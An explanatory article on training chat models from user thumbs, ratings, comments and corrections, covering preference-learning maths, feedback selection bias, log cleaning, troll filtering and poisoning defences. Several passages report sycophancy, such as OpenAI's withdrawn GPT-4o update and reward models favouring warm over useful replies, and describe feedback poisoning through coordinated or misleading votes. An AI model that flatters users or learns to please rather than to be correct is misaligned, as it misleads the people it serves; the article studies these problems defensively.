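# Training chat models on feedback from their users: thumbs, ratings, comments and corrections

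## The four formats and how they reach the model

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most chat products let users judge the model's replies, and the developer can use those judgements to train later versions. A judgement that a user gives on purpose is called explicit feedback. Developers also infer approval from behaviour that users don't intend as a judgement, such as whether they continue the conversation.

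Explicit feedback comes in four formats. Thumbs feedback is a one-click positive or negative mark on a single reply; some apps offer a heart or a similar reaction, which can only be positive. A rating is a number on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars, for a reply or a whole conversation. A comment is free text about what was good or bad, typed in a feedback box or in the chat. A correction is a better reply, or part of one, that the user supplies, often by editing the model's text.

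### One faulty summary, four reactions

Suppose a user pastes a company's annual report into the chat and asks for a 100-word summary. The model writes 180 words and gives sales growth as 12% instead of the report's 21%.

The user might click thumbs down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and the developer can safely infer little more than that. The click doesn't show whether the user objected to the length, the wrong figure, or something else, such as the tone. It also doesn't show how serious the problem was, so a summary with one clumsy sentence could get the same mark. A developer who goes back to the conversation can count the words, but has to read the annual report to find the wrong figure.

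A rating of two stars out of five would also indicate how poor the user found the summary, but the rating's exact meaning is less clear. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a sample scale on which 2 means a partially correct but confusing or incomplete reply and 1 means an incorrect or unhelpful one. The summary could fit either description, depending on how much the growth figure matters. A user who sees only a row of stars doesn't have these definitions, and a more lenient user with the same opinion might give three.

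The comment "too long, and the growth figure is wrong" identifies both faults, so the developer can now treat them separately, but it does not give the right figure. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, distinguish feedback that only marks a reply as wrong, feedback that points out the problem, and feedback that explains how to fix it. The user's comment points out the problem, and it would explain the fix if the user added "it should be 21%".

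Their experiments also suggest how much such information helps. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts, some by swapping one name or number for another, and asked models to improve the altered answers with and without simulated feedback. The small model Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it. Feedback from real conversations produced gains of similar size, but in that test the repairs were scored by a language model whose scores agreed only weakly with a human check.

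Comments can also be purely personal. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it is not vegan, the developer learns nothing about what the next person wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the complaints and requests for changes that users make in real chats, and it judged that 47.9% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Both complaints about the summary would belong in that group.

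Finally, the user might paste in a corrected 100-word summary with the figure 21%. This reaction gives the developer the most information of the four, because the developer can compare the two texts and see every change, though not the reasons for the changes. If the user also dropped a sentence about staff costs, that sentence may have been wrong, or dull, or just the easiest thing to cut. Corrections can also be partial. A hurried user might change 12 to 21 and leave the other 179 words alone, and a model that learned to copy that text would learn the excess length along with the right figure.

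None of the formats can carry information that the user does not have. A user who never opens the annual report will not notice the 12% and may well click thumbs up. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this situation in *Learning through Discernment*, training a small model every night on the attempts that its users seemed happy with. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether their task was done, 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The users were simulated and the models tiny by current standards, so the figure should not be applied to a commercial product, but the same problem can arise whenever a polite user cannot check the work.

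### The basic training methods

The prompt $x$ consists of the user's request and any earlier conversation, and $y$ is the model's reply. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Training moves probability from some replies to others. In the example, the developer wants the policy to put less probability on long summaries with wrong figures.

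Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It trains the model to reproduce given replies word by word, so it needs replies worth copying, such as the user's corrected summary rather than the original.

The other standard route goes through a reward model, a second model that predicts the judgement a reply would get and expresses it as a number $r(x,y)$. Developers usually train it on preference pairs, each made of two replies to the same prompt with one marked as better. With $y_w$ for the better reply and $y_l$ for the worse, the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

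$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores the fixed summary 1.5 and the original −0.5, the difference is 2, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the fixed one is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Pushed too far, this can ruin the text, since the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, mention grammar as one thing that may suffer. Developers therefore keep a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. The policy maximises

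$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two distributions lie apart and $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Divide the policy's probability for the better reply $y_w$ by the reference model's, and call the logarithm of the result $\Delta_w$. Let $\Delta_l$ be the same quantity for the worse reply $y_l$. For each preference pair DPO minimises

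$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big).$$

In words, relative to the reference model, the better reply should gain more probability than the worse one.

### Why a single thumb does not fit a method built for pairs

The Bradley–Terry and DPO formulas both require two replies, but the log for the thumbs-down on the summary contains only one, because the user saw only one. Such a judgement is called unpaired feedback. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that user feedback is normally unpaired, since paid raters generally produce the pairs, while users can produce single judgements on a far larger scale.

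A developer might think of borrowing a partner from elsewhere in the log, say a birthday poem that another user liked. The mathematics shows why this fails. The policy that maximises the reinforcement learning objective satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x).$$

The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's replies to that prompt would earn. $V(x)$ cancels when the equation for one reply is subtracted from the equation for another reply to the same prompt, so DPO doesn't need to compute it. It remains when there is only one reply. Comparing a poem with a summary leaves two different values, one for each prompt, so the comparison mixes the quality of the replies with the difficulty of the requests. For example, users might have disliked almost any summary of that annual report and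 liked almost any poem.

One way around this is to train the reward model as a classifier that predicts whether a single reply will get a positive mark. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with heart reactions, which they call implicit signals even though users give them deliberately. Another is to estimate the missing baseline. Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict $V(x)$, while KTO, the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, compares each reply with a reference level computed from other examples in the training batch. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) attributes the main difference between KTO and the closely related BCO to the choice of that level. A third option is to obtain a second reply to the same prompt, which a user's written correction already provides.

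| Format | What the log holds for the summary | How training can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | prompt, reply, "down" | a reward model that predicts thumbs; methods for unpaired feedback |
| Rating | prompt, reply, 2 | a reward model that predicts the score; methods for unpaired feedback that accept a number |
| Comment | prompt, reply, text | usually after conversion into a label, a score or a revised reply |
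| Correction | prompt, reply, fixed reply | supervised fine-tuning on the fixed reply; a preference pair of fixed over original |

### Users and annotators

Most published preference data comes from annotators, whom developers pay to judge replies under written guidelines. Lambert describes instructions that cover many corner cases and priorities, and contracts under which a vendor delivers data in weekly batches. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones.

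An annotator would probably notice that the summary runs to 180 words and, if the guidelines required it, look up the growth figure. The annotator would not know that the summary has to fit on a slide, or whether 120 words would have been enough. The user knows both because they have a real need for the text. Han and colleagues base their case for user feedback on this difference. They argue that annotators stand in for the public and follow guidelines that reflect what researchers thought the public wanted.

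Users follow no guidelines, and nobody checks their clicks. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers reviewed replies from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. They rated 89.7% of the replies that users had liked as good, against 82.5% of those without any feedback, so a thumbs-up did carry some information. But they also rated as good 53.2% of the replies that users had flagged as nonsensical. Some of this disagreement is presumably due to users' carelessness or mischief, and some may be due to crowdworkers not knowing what the user wanted. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

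Users also judge the answers to their own prompts. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether one person should both write the prompt and judge the answer, since this may encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. A developer can give the two roles to different annotators, but can't separate them when the feedback comes from users.

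### From click to release

When a user clicks to give feedback, the company also receives the conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, according to *Is my data used for model training?* In the example, the company would receive the annual report that the user pasted in as well as the thumb.

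The next step is cleaning the logs. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the whole cycle for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They filter the logs for privacy and safety, thin out similar prompts, and then adjust the mixture, for example by limiting each character to 3% of the conversations.

Nie and colleagues used annotators' rankings as the main reward because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Smaller models predicted whether a reply would draw a thumb, a heart or a written comment. The comment model predicted only whether the user would write something, so "too long, and the growth figure is wrong" would count only as a yes. In the end, they kept two signals, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues the chat, and used them to choose which generated replies to fine-tune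 on.

Before release, the developer evaluates the new model offline, on stored prompts, and then usually in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. At Meta, each version typically gets 10% of the traffic for a week. OpenAI lists offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test that includes thumbs among its measures. Thumbs can influence a model twice, as a reward during training and as evidence for releasing it. Han and colleagues propose a third use, between training and the A/B test. Across ten model versions, their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users, and they suggest holding back versions that score worse, alongside separate checks on safety and helpfulness. The separate checks matter because, if most users miss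 the wrong growth figure, neither training nor an A/B test that counts thumbs will penalize the model for it.

### From the self-feeding chatbot to ChatGPT

The idea of learning from conversations after deployment predates ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot. Whenever its partner seemed unhappy, the chatbot asked what it should have said. The partners were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, so the study was closer to a simulation of deployment than to actual deployment.

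BlenderBot 3 became available to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, pick a reason from a menu after a thumbs-down, and add free text. Xu and colleagues trained a successor on the thumbs and menu choices, but not the free text, and the share of replies rated good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%. The training also used crowdworkers' labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to user feedback alone.

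Developers trained commercial assistants on annotators' preferences, following the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022. In 2024, KTO and work by Richemond and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced methods for unpaired feedback, but both teams tested them on existing datasets, not on thumbs ratings from a live product.

In 2025 OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it teaches its models to apply its written principles partly through "user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". It published the post when it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

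## Who gives feedback, and how the logs are cleaned

### How often users give feedback

Most replies get no explicit feedback. The best-documented public case is BlenderBot 3, for which Xu and colleagues published statistics. From August to November 2022, the chatbot wrote 2.76 million replies in about 228,000 conversations. In that period, 31% of users clicked a thumb at least once and 19% of conversations contained a click, but only about 4.5% of replies got one.

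All three percentages describe the same clicks, so a feedback rate is hard to interpret without its unit. The clicks came from only about one in five conversations. There was about one click for every two conversations overall, so the conversations with feedback averaged about two and a half clicks each. A developer who trains on such a log learns from a fairly small group of keen users.

Newer products have lower rates per reply. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's engineers use. Over nine weeks in 2025, 372 engineers sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumb on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found thumbs on fewer than 2% of the reports written by Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research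 assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counted votes on 690 (2.5%) of the 27,587 comments from a public tool that reviews scientific papers. Heart reactions at Meta were rarer, at about 0.1%.

People give far more feedback when asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants in a trial of a genetics assistant to report on each analysis they completed, and received 96 reports for 111 conversations. A commercial product can't expect that rate from people who never joined a study, but the gap is large enough to suggest that low feedback rates are partly due to design.

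### Why most people stay silent

Nam and colleagues attribute the lack of clicks to low motivation, since an engineer trying to fix a bug has to interrupt the work to click and gets nothing for it. The same engineers did react in their next messages. An automatic sentiment classifier detected approval or annoyance in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was roughly seven times as common as approval.

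For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced users of chat models. The interviews dealt mainly with corrections that users type into the chat, but most of the reasons for not making them would apply to a feedback box too. Many participants found it easier to repeat the request, start a new chat, try a competing model or repair the text themselves. Several could see that a reply was wrong but struggled to explain why. The inexperienced users mostly gave up, and some hadn't known they could give feedback.

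These habits make a lack of feedback hard to interpret. A user who fixes a bad summary without reporting it leaves the same record as one who likes a good summary and closes the window. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about behaviour such as copying a reply, which a satisfied user may have no reason to do. A developer who treats every reply without a like as a failure will mislabel most of the good replies.

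In a second study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do one task with ordinary ChatGPT and another with an interface that contained six aids for giving feedback. The aids led people to give more and better feedback. This was a laboratory comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would keep using the aids after the first week.

### How selective clicking can reverse a comparison

Users are more likely to react to some replies than to others, which produces selection bias in the feedback data. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that whether a judgement exists depends on what it would have been. If users clicked at random, rare feedback would be only a small problem, because a large product would still collect plenty.

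Suppose a developer compares two models on 1,000 replies each. A reply counts as good if its user would approve of it when asked. Model A gives 850 good replies. Users click "like" on 2% of the good ones and "dislike" on 8% of the bad ones, because annoyed users are more likely to click. Model B gives 800 good replies, but its tone is warmer, and users click "like" on 4% of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
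|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 850 | 800 |
| Likes | 17 (2% of 850) | 32 (4% of 800) |
| Bad replies | 150 | 200 |
| Dislikes | 12 (8% of 150) | 16 (8% of 200) |
| Share of clicks that are likes | 59% | 67% |
| Share of replies that are good | 85% | 80% |

The clicks make both models look much worse than they are, and they put the worse model first. If $q$ is the true share of good replies, $a$ the chance that a user likes a good reply and $b$ the chance that a user dislikes a bad one, then on average

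$$\frac{\text{likes}}{\text{dislikes}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

A's true ratio of good to bad replies, 5.67, is divided by four, while B's true ratio, 4, is divided by only two. The formula doesn't depend on the number of replies, so with ten million replies per model the developer would get the same wrong ranking with more confidence.

BlenderBot 3's data have the same pattern. Likes made up about half of all clicks, although crowdworkers rated 83% of the chatbot's replies as good. Crowdworkers and users don't always agree on what is good, but their disagreement would have to be very large to explain this gap of more than 30 points. A rough estimate from the crowdworkers' ratings and Xu and colleagues' published click counts is that users liked 2% of the good replies and disliked 6% of the bad ones.

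A reward model that learns to predict likes would also have this bias, scoring a reply in B's warm style twice as high as an equally good one in A's plainer style. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy towards warmer replies, whether or not they were more useful.

### Weighting by the inverse chance

Survey researchers have a standard remedy called inverse-probability weighting. If a user judges only one in fifty replies of some kind, each judgement of that kind should count for fifty replies. Let $f_i$ be 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, and let $p_i$ be the chance that reply $i$ would get a judgement. The corrected estimate is

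$$\hat q = \frac{\sum_i f_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i},$$

where the sums run over the replies that users judged. Each of A's likes counts for 1/0.02 = 50 replies and each dislike for 1/0.08 = 12.5. The 17 likes then stand for 850 replies and the 12 dislikes for 150, which gives the correct 85%. B's likes count for 25 replies each and its estimate comes out at 80%, so the ranking is right again. In training, the developer can multiply each example's contribution to the loss by the same weight.

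The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a single accidental like now counts for 50 replies. With 1,000 replies per model, chance would typically move each estimate by about 5 points, which is as large as the difference between A and B. With a million replies, which a large product can collect, the noise falls below 0.2 points.

A harder problem is that the developer doesn't know $p_i$. The example gave these chances, but a real log for Model A would contain only 1,000 replies, 17 likes and 12 dislikes. Those counts fit 850 good replies if users like 2% of the good ones and dislike 8% of the bad ones. They fit 500 good replies just as well if those chances are 3.4% and 2.4%, or 950 if they are 1.8% and 24%. The developer has two counts but three unknowns, the number of good replies and the two chances, and more data of the same kind won't show which combination is true.

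One can estimate the chance that a user judges a reply from something the log shows, such as the topic. If users judge 10% of replies about code and 1% of replies about recipes, each judgement about a recipe gets ten times the weight of one about code. This works as long as good and bad replies on the same topic are equally likely to get a click. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated users who reacted more often to bad replies. They used replies from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply, and counted high scores as good. Of these replies, 62.5% were good, but the raw share of likes was 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%. When the simulated users' clicking depended on the topic and not on quality, the same weighting was almost exact.

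Morandi and Viswanathan got closer by adding assumptions about how users behave. In their best model, they assumed that users like around 7% of good replies and are about 2.5 times as likely to react to a bad one, but allowed both figures to vary. With this model they estimated that 55% of replies were good, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. As they varied the strength of the bias, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. That is much better than the raw share of likes at most settings, but the 95% interval is far too wide to separate two chat models that differ by 5 points. The test also favoured their model, because the simulated users liked good replies at an average rate of 7%, the value at the centre of the assumption.

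According to the paper, operators can estimate both quantities from any feedback channel without knowing which replies were good. The example above casts doubt on this, because Model A's log has fewer dislikes than likes even though its users are four times as likely to react to a bad reply than to a good one. Even the correct value for one model can mislead when the developer applies it to another. A developer who somehow learned that the factor for A was four, and also used it for B, would estimate 85% for A and 89% for B. The developer would still choose the wrong model, because the warmer tone had changed how people click.

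The developer therefore needs data beyond voluntary clicks. The product can ask users to rate a random sample of replies, perhaps one in a thousand, so that the choice of replies doesn't depend on the user's mood. People can ignore the request, and those who answer may still be unusual, but answering takes less effort than clicking unprompted. The developer can also have annotators rate a random sample that includes replies nobody clicked on, as Xu and colleagues did. The developer can then estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each model version, but the estimates rely on the annotators' idea of a good reply.

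### Consent, retention and personal data

Before doing any of this arithmetic, the developer has to decide which conversations it may keep and use. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down often changes whether it may use a conversation, as in OpenAI's exception to its training opt-out. Anthropic has a similar exception for business customers. By default it does not train on data from products such as Claude for Work or its API, but it may train on chats and coding sessions that people send as feedback. An employee can therefore make a work conversation available for training with one click, which the employer may not expect.

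Providers also decide what to store as part of the conversation when a user gives feedback. Anthropic keeps the text and the user's custom styles and preferences, but leaves out raw content that Claude fetched through a connector, such as a file in Google Drive. The feedback record would therefore include an annual report that the user pasted into the chat, but not the raw file if Claude fetched it through the connector.

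Rating a reply with a thumb can also lead to a person reading the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI may undermine users' own judgement, used automatic classifiers on about 1.5 million randomly sampled Claude conversations, and no human read the raw text. But a human labeller reviewed 50 conversations from Claude's thumbs data to check the classifiers. Many users probably don't consider that rating one reply may let someone read everything before it.

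Published datasets need stricter handling, because nobody can withdraw them after release. BlenderBot 3's users agreed not to type personal information, but the developers still removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the text. Haddad and colleagues released data only from Asta users who had opted in. They dropped every query in which a language model detected personal information, which was less than 1% of the queries. They also scrambled the report identifiers and published no user identifiers.

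Dropping a whole conversation is safer than blanking out a name, since a job title and a town may be enough to identify someone. But CVs, medical letters and family disputes are full of personal details, so a strict filter leaves the developer with less feedback on these subjects.

Privacy measures can also make other cleaning harder. A developer can't tell that one person sent 400 suspicious dislikes without knowing that they came from the same account. Haddad and colleagues kept pseudonymous user identifiers inside the institute and used them for their analysis. A company that unlinks feedback from users before using it would have to check accounts first, or replace each user's ID with a random code that stays the same across conversations.

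### Duplicates, spam and buttons that mislead

Automated traffic is the easiest to remove. Haddad and colleagues filtered out bots before they analysed anything. Duplicates are harder to handle. If a user clicks a thumb off and on again, the log should end up with one judgement. If a riddle spreads on social media and 5,000 people paste it into the chat, their judgements are all genuine, but without a limit the riddle will be overrepresented in the training data. Developers usually thin out such prompts, as Meta does for its chat characters. It makes sense to average the judgements before deleting the copies, because fifty opinions on the same question contain more information than one.

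Developers also have to work out what users meant when they clicked a button. The paper-review tool lets authors mark a comment as "resolved", but some apparently did this to get rid of comments they disagreed with. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found the mark on 24% of the comments that users had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, so it isn't a reliable sign of a useful comment. Votes can also reflect faults outside the model. Text garbled during file conversion led to 6% of the most disliked comments, and training the model to avoid those comments would penalize it for the conversion software's errors.

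Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment classifier mistook pasted error messages for user anger, because error messages are full of words such as "failed" and "fatal". They used a language model to separate the engineers' own words from the pasted logs, then classified only the engineers' words. Developers who collect comments typed in the chat need the same step, or they will mistake requests for help with a crash for complaints about the model.

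### Separating helpful from hostile users

Some people talk to a public chatbot to provoke it. Xu and colleagues used the safety classifier already running in BlenderBot 3 to divide its conversations into a standard group and an adversarial group. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. The adversarial group held 60,128 of the 227,637 conversations, or 26% (rounded to about 30% in the paper's summary). They describe the threshold as fairly arbitrary, but it did separate two kinds of behaviour. Crowdworkers rated 75% of users' own messages as good in the standard group and 45% in the adversarial one.

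Deleting the adversarial group would be a mistake. BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies about four times as often in those conversations, 2.4% against 0.6%, and the developers needed these cases to teach the model to cope with provocation. Xu and colleagues also concluded that much of the group's feedback was genuine. Someone who insults a chatbot may still be right that its answer made no sense, so rudeness is a weak guide to whose judgements the developer should trust.

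Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied this question by training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using messages whose correct labels they knew. They divided 200 reliably labeled messages among imaginary users, about ten each, and made half of the users trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They then trained the classifier on the resulting labels and tested it on clean data.

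All the filters in this test start the same way. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Filtering by message discards each label that contradicts the prediction. Filtering by user counts how often each person's labels contradict the predictions and discards everything from anyone above a threshold. A combined filter removes the worst users first, then individual suspicious labels from the others.

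| Filter | Error with ordinary trolls | Error when all users are honest | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 4% | 21% |
| By message | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| By user | 23% | 6% | 38% |
| By user and by message | 12% | 5% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 4% | 5% |

Filtering by user alone did worse than filtering by message, because trolls labelled some messages correctly and the filter discarded those labels too. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls, because a slightly odd label is much more suspicious when the same person has a record of odd labels. The combined filter can use that record without relying on it for everyone. It caught 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct.

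The approach fails against the "gaslight" trolls in the last column, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always labelled them safe. None of the methods did better than using no filter, and those in the table did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. The model learns the false labels, so its predictions match those of the trolls and the correct labels start to look suspicious.

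Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users. It scored each message partly on its own text and partly on the average score of the same user's other messages, and identified poor messages more accurately than scoring the text alone did. This supports the idea that users who behave badly once tend to do so again, though the test covered rude or nonsensical messages, not false feedback.

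Xu and colleagues then applied filtering by user to real thumbs. Their reward model, trained on BlenderBot 3's 94,428 clicks, agreed with crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often with the model's predictions raised agreement to 82.0%. A reward model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered clicks brought it to 89.2%. Filtering helped much less than using labels from a more reliable source, though the comparison favours the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers also supplied the test answers.

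The reward model was itself a useful filter. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller chatbot directly on users' thumbs, its score for overlap with expert-written answers fell from 16.5 to 15.2. When they instead trained a reward model on the thumbs and used it to label all the replies, the score was 16.8. A reward model averages over thousands of clicks, which smooths out individual errors but not a bias that most users share.

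A filter based on disagreement can also discard good feedback, a problem the BlenderBot figures don't measure. An accountant who checks every number in a summary will dislike replies that everyone else likes, so the filter will treat the accountant like a troll. The same could happen to people with unusual needs, or to speakers of a language in which the model performs badly. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone read a sample of what the filter removes, and by comparing people with others who ask for similar things.

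### One account's influence and matters of taste

Honest users can also distort the data by giving far more feedback than others. If 1,000 people each leave one judgement and one enthusiast leaves 500, the enthusiast supplies a third of the data. The simplest remedy is to count each account as at most $c$ judgements, by giving each judgement from a user who has left $n$ of them the weight $\min(1, c/n)$. A limit of five reduces the enthusiast's share to 0.5%.

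The right limit on feedback per account depends on the purpose. A low limit makes the data more representative of all the people who click, but it discards detail from those who know the product best. It doesn't add any data from users who never click. Because one person can open several accounts, a developer also has to watch for groups of new accounts that behave alike.

Even a careful and honest judgement may reflect only one person's taste, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 47.9% suggests that this is common among complaints typed in chats. The developer can save a comment such as "I hate bullet points" in that user's preferences and leave it out of training for everyone else, but a complaint about a wrong growth figure should count for all users.

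Thumbs are harder to sort because a click doesn't include a reason. If a user has left many thumbs, the developer can compare each one with that user's habits. A dislike on a long reply is weak evidence against that reply if the user dislikes nearly all long replies. But users often leave only one thumb, and then the developer can only look for agreement among people who asked for similar things, which favours the majority's taste. If 70% of users prefer short answers, the other 30% will get short answers too, unless the product lets them choose.

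### Deliberate poisoning and defences

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that an ordinary user's votes can change what a model tells everyone. They call for stronger defences against malicious feedback that follows the product's rules.

Several of the cleaning steps above help. A cap on each account makes it harder to push a message, and a filter by user may catch an attacker with a bad record. Neither is enough on its own, because an attacker can open more accounts, and the "gaslight" results show that a filter which learns from the votes can end up favoring the people it should remove.

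Developers can also defend against an attacker's false labels by changing the training objective. Many existing methods allow for some wrong labels but treat the errors as random. An attacker's errors all point in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as random errors do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies this gap and proposes versions of DPO for when someone has deliberately reversed a limited number of preference labels. To use them, a developer needs a realistic estimate of that number. These versions also apply to preference pairs, so a developer who trains on single thumbs would need an equivalent for unpaired feedback.

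It is probably safest to give votes less weight on factual content. A thumbs-up is reasonable evidence that a user found an explanation clear, but poor evidence that a company went bankrupt or that a piece of code is secure. A developer can check factual claims against trusted sources and run security tests on code before using likes to reinforce either. This takes more work than counting votes, but it can also catch errors that honest users miss, such as a wrong growth figure in a summary they liked.

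Developers can also look for damage after training. They can ask the model the same factual and security questions before and after it trains on a new batch of feedback, and investigate any answer that changed without a good reason. This check will miss false claims on subjects the questions don't cover. To repair the model, developers need a record of which judgements went into each version, so they can remove the bad ones and retrain.

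Ju and colleagues mention that trusted users of a chatbot, rather than algorithms, might review disputed feedback, much as Wikipedia's editors find and undo vandalism. They did not test the idea. Chatbot conversations are private, unlike Wikipedia pages, so volunteers could review only what other users had agreed to share.

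## Thumbs up and thumbs down

### How much a click reveals

After cleaning the logs, the developer has to decide how far to trust each click. The best public evidence is still the review of BlenderBot 3's replies, in which Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each reply and recorded the majority's verdict. The full results group the dislikes by the reason users picked from the menu.

| User's click | Replies checked | Rated good by crowdworkers |
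|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| No click | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, "other" | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down, "nonsensical" | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, "off topic" | 1,495 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers rated liked replies as good only seven percentage points more often than replies without a click. Dislikes were more informative. With each reason for a dislike weighted by how often users chose it, crowdworkers rated about 49% of disliked replies as good. Compared with no click, a like almost doubles the odds of a good rating, while a dislike cuts them to about a fifth. A developer who treats every disliked reply as bad will still contradict the crowdworkers about half the time.

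The crowdworkers aren't always right, though, because an outsider can miss a fault that matters to the user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same weakness in an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare answers. They selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had repaired a faulty answer only when it received feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the repaired and unrepaired answers. It preferred the repaired one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real chats. The second figure is less reliable because it is harder to tell whether an answer from a real chat has been repaired.

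LLM judges also struggle to predict clicks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on the output of a research assistant that personalises its reports. Users had liked two thirds of the outputs in the test, and no judge did significantly better than a rule that always predicts "liked". Clicks can thus contain information about users' wishes that a developer can't easily get from a model reading the same text.

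Thumbs also correlate with whether people keep using a product. Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' first-day reactions with their activity 8 to 14 days later. When the share of thumbs-up was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 5% higher. The same difference in hearts went with 8% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who were already enthusiastic may click more and stay longer.

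### What users object to

A thumbs down doesn't show what the user disliked, and the reason may have nothing to do with the text of the response. Users may click it because the app took a minute to answer or lost an uploaded file, since it is the nearest button for complaining.

User feedback can penalize justified refusals. A user who asks for help forging a signature will probably dislike a refusal, however polite. Han and colleagues found that their reward model for hearts sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users rarely react warmly to them. They tried filtering out such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward during reinforcement learning.

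Many developers know that thumbs are ambiguous. In the interviews for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), 17 people who build products on language models described collecting user feedback, and at least six doubted the value of simple signals such as thumbs and stars.

The easiest way to learn why users disliked a reply is to give them a menu of reasons. In the BlenderBot 3 data, crowdworkers also rated most of the replies marked "off topic" as bad, but they rated most of those marked "other" as good. A developer could therefore give the "off topic" replies more weight in training. Reasons also help send each complaint to the right person. An engineer can look into slow replies, and someone who knows the safety rules can review disliked refusals.

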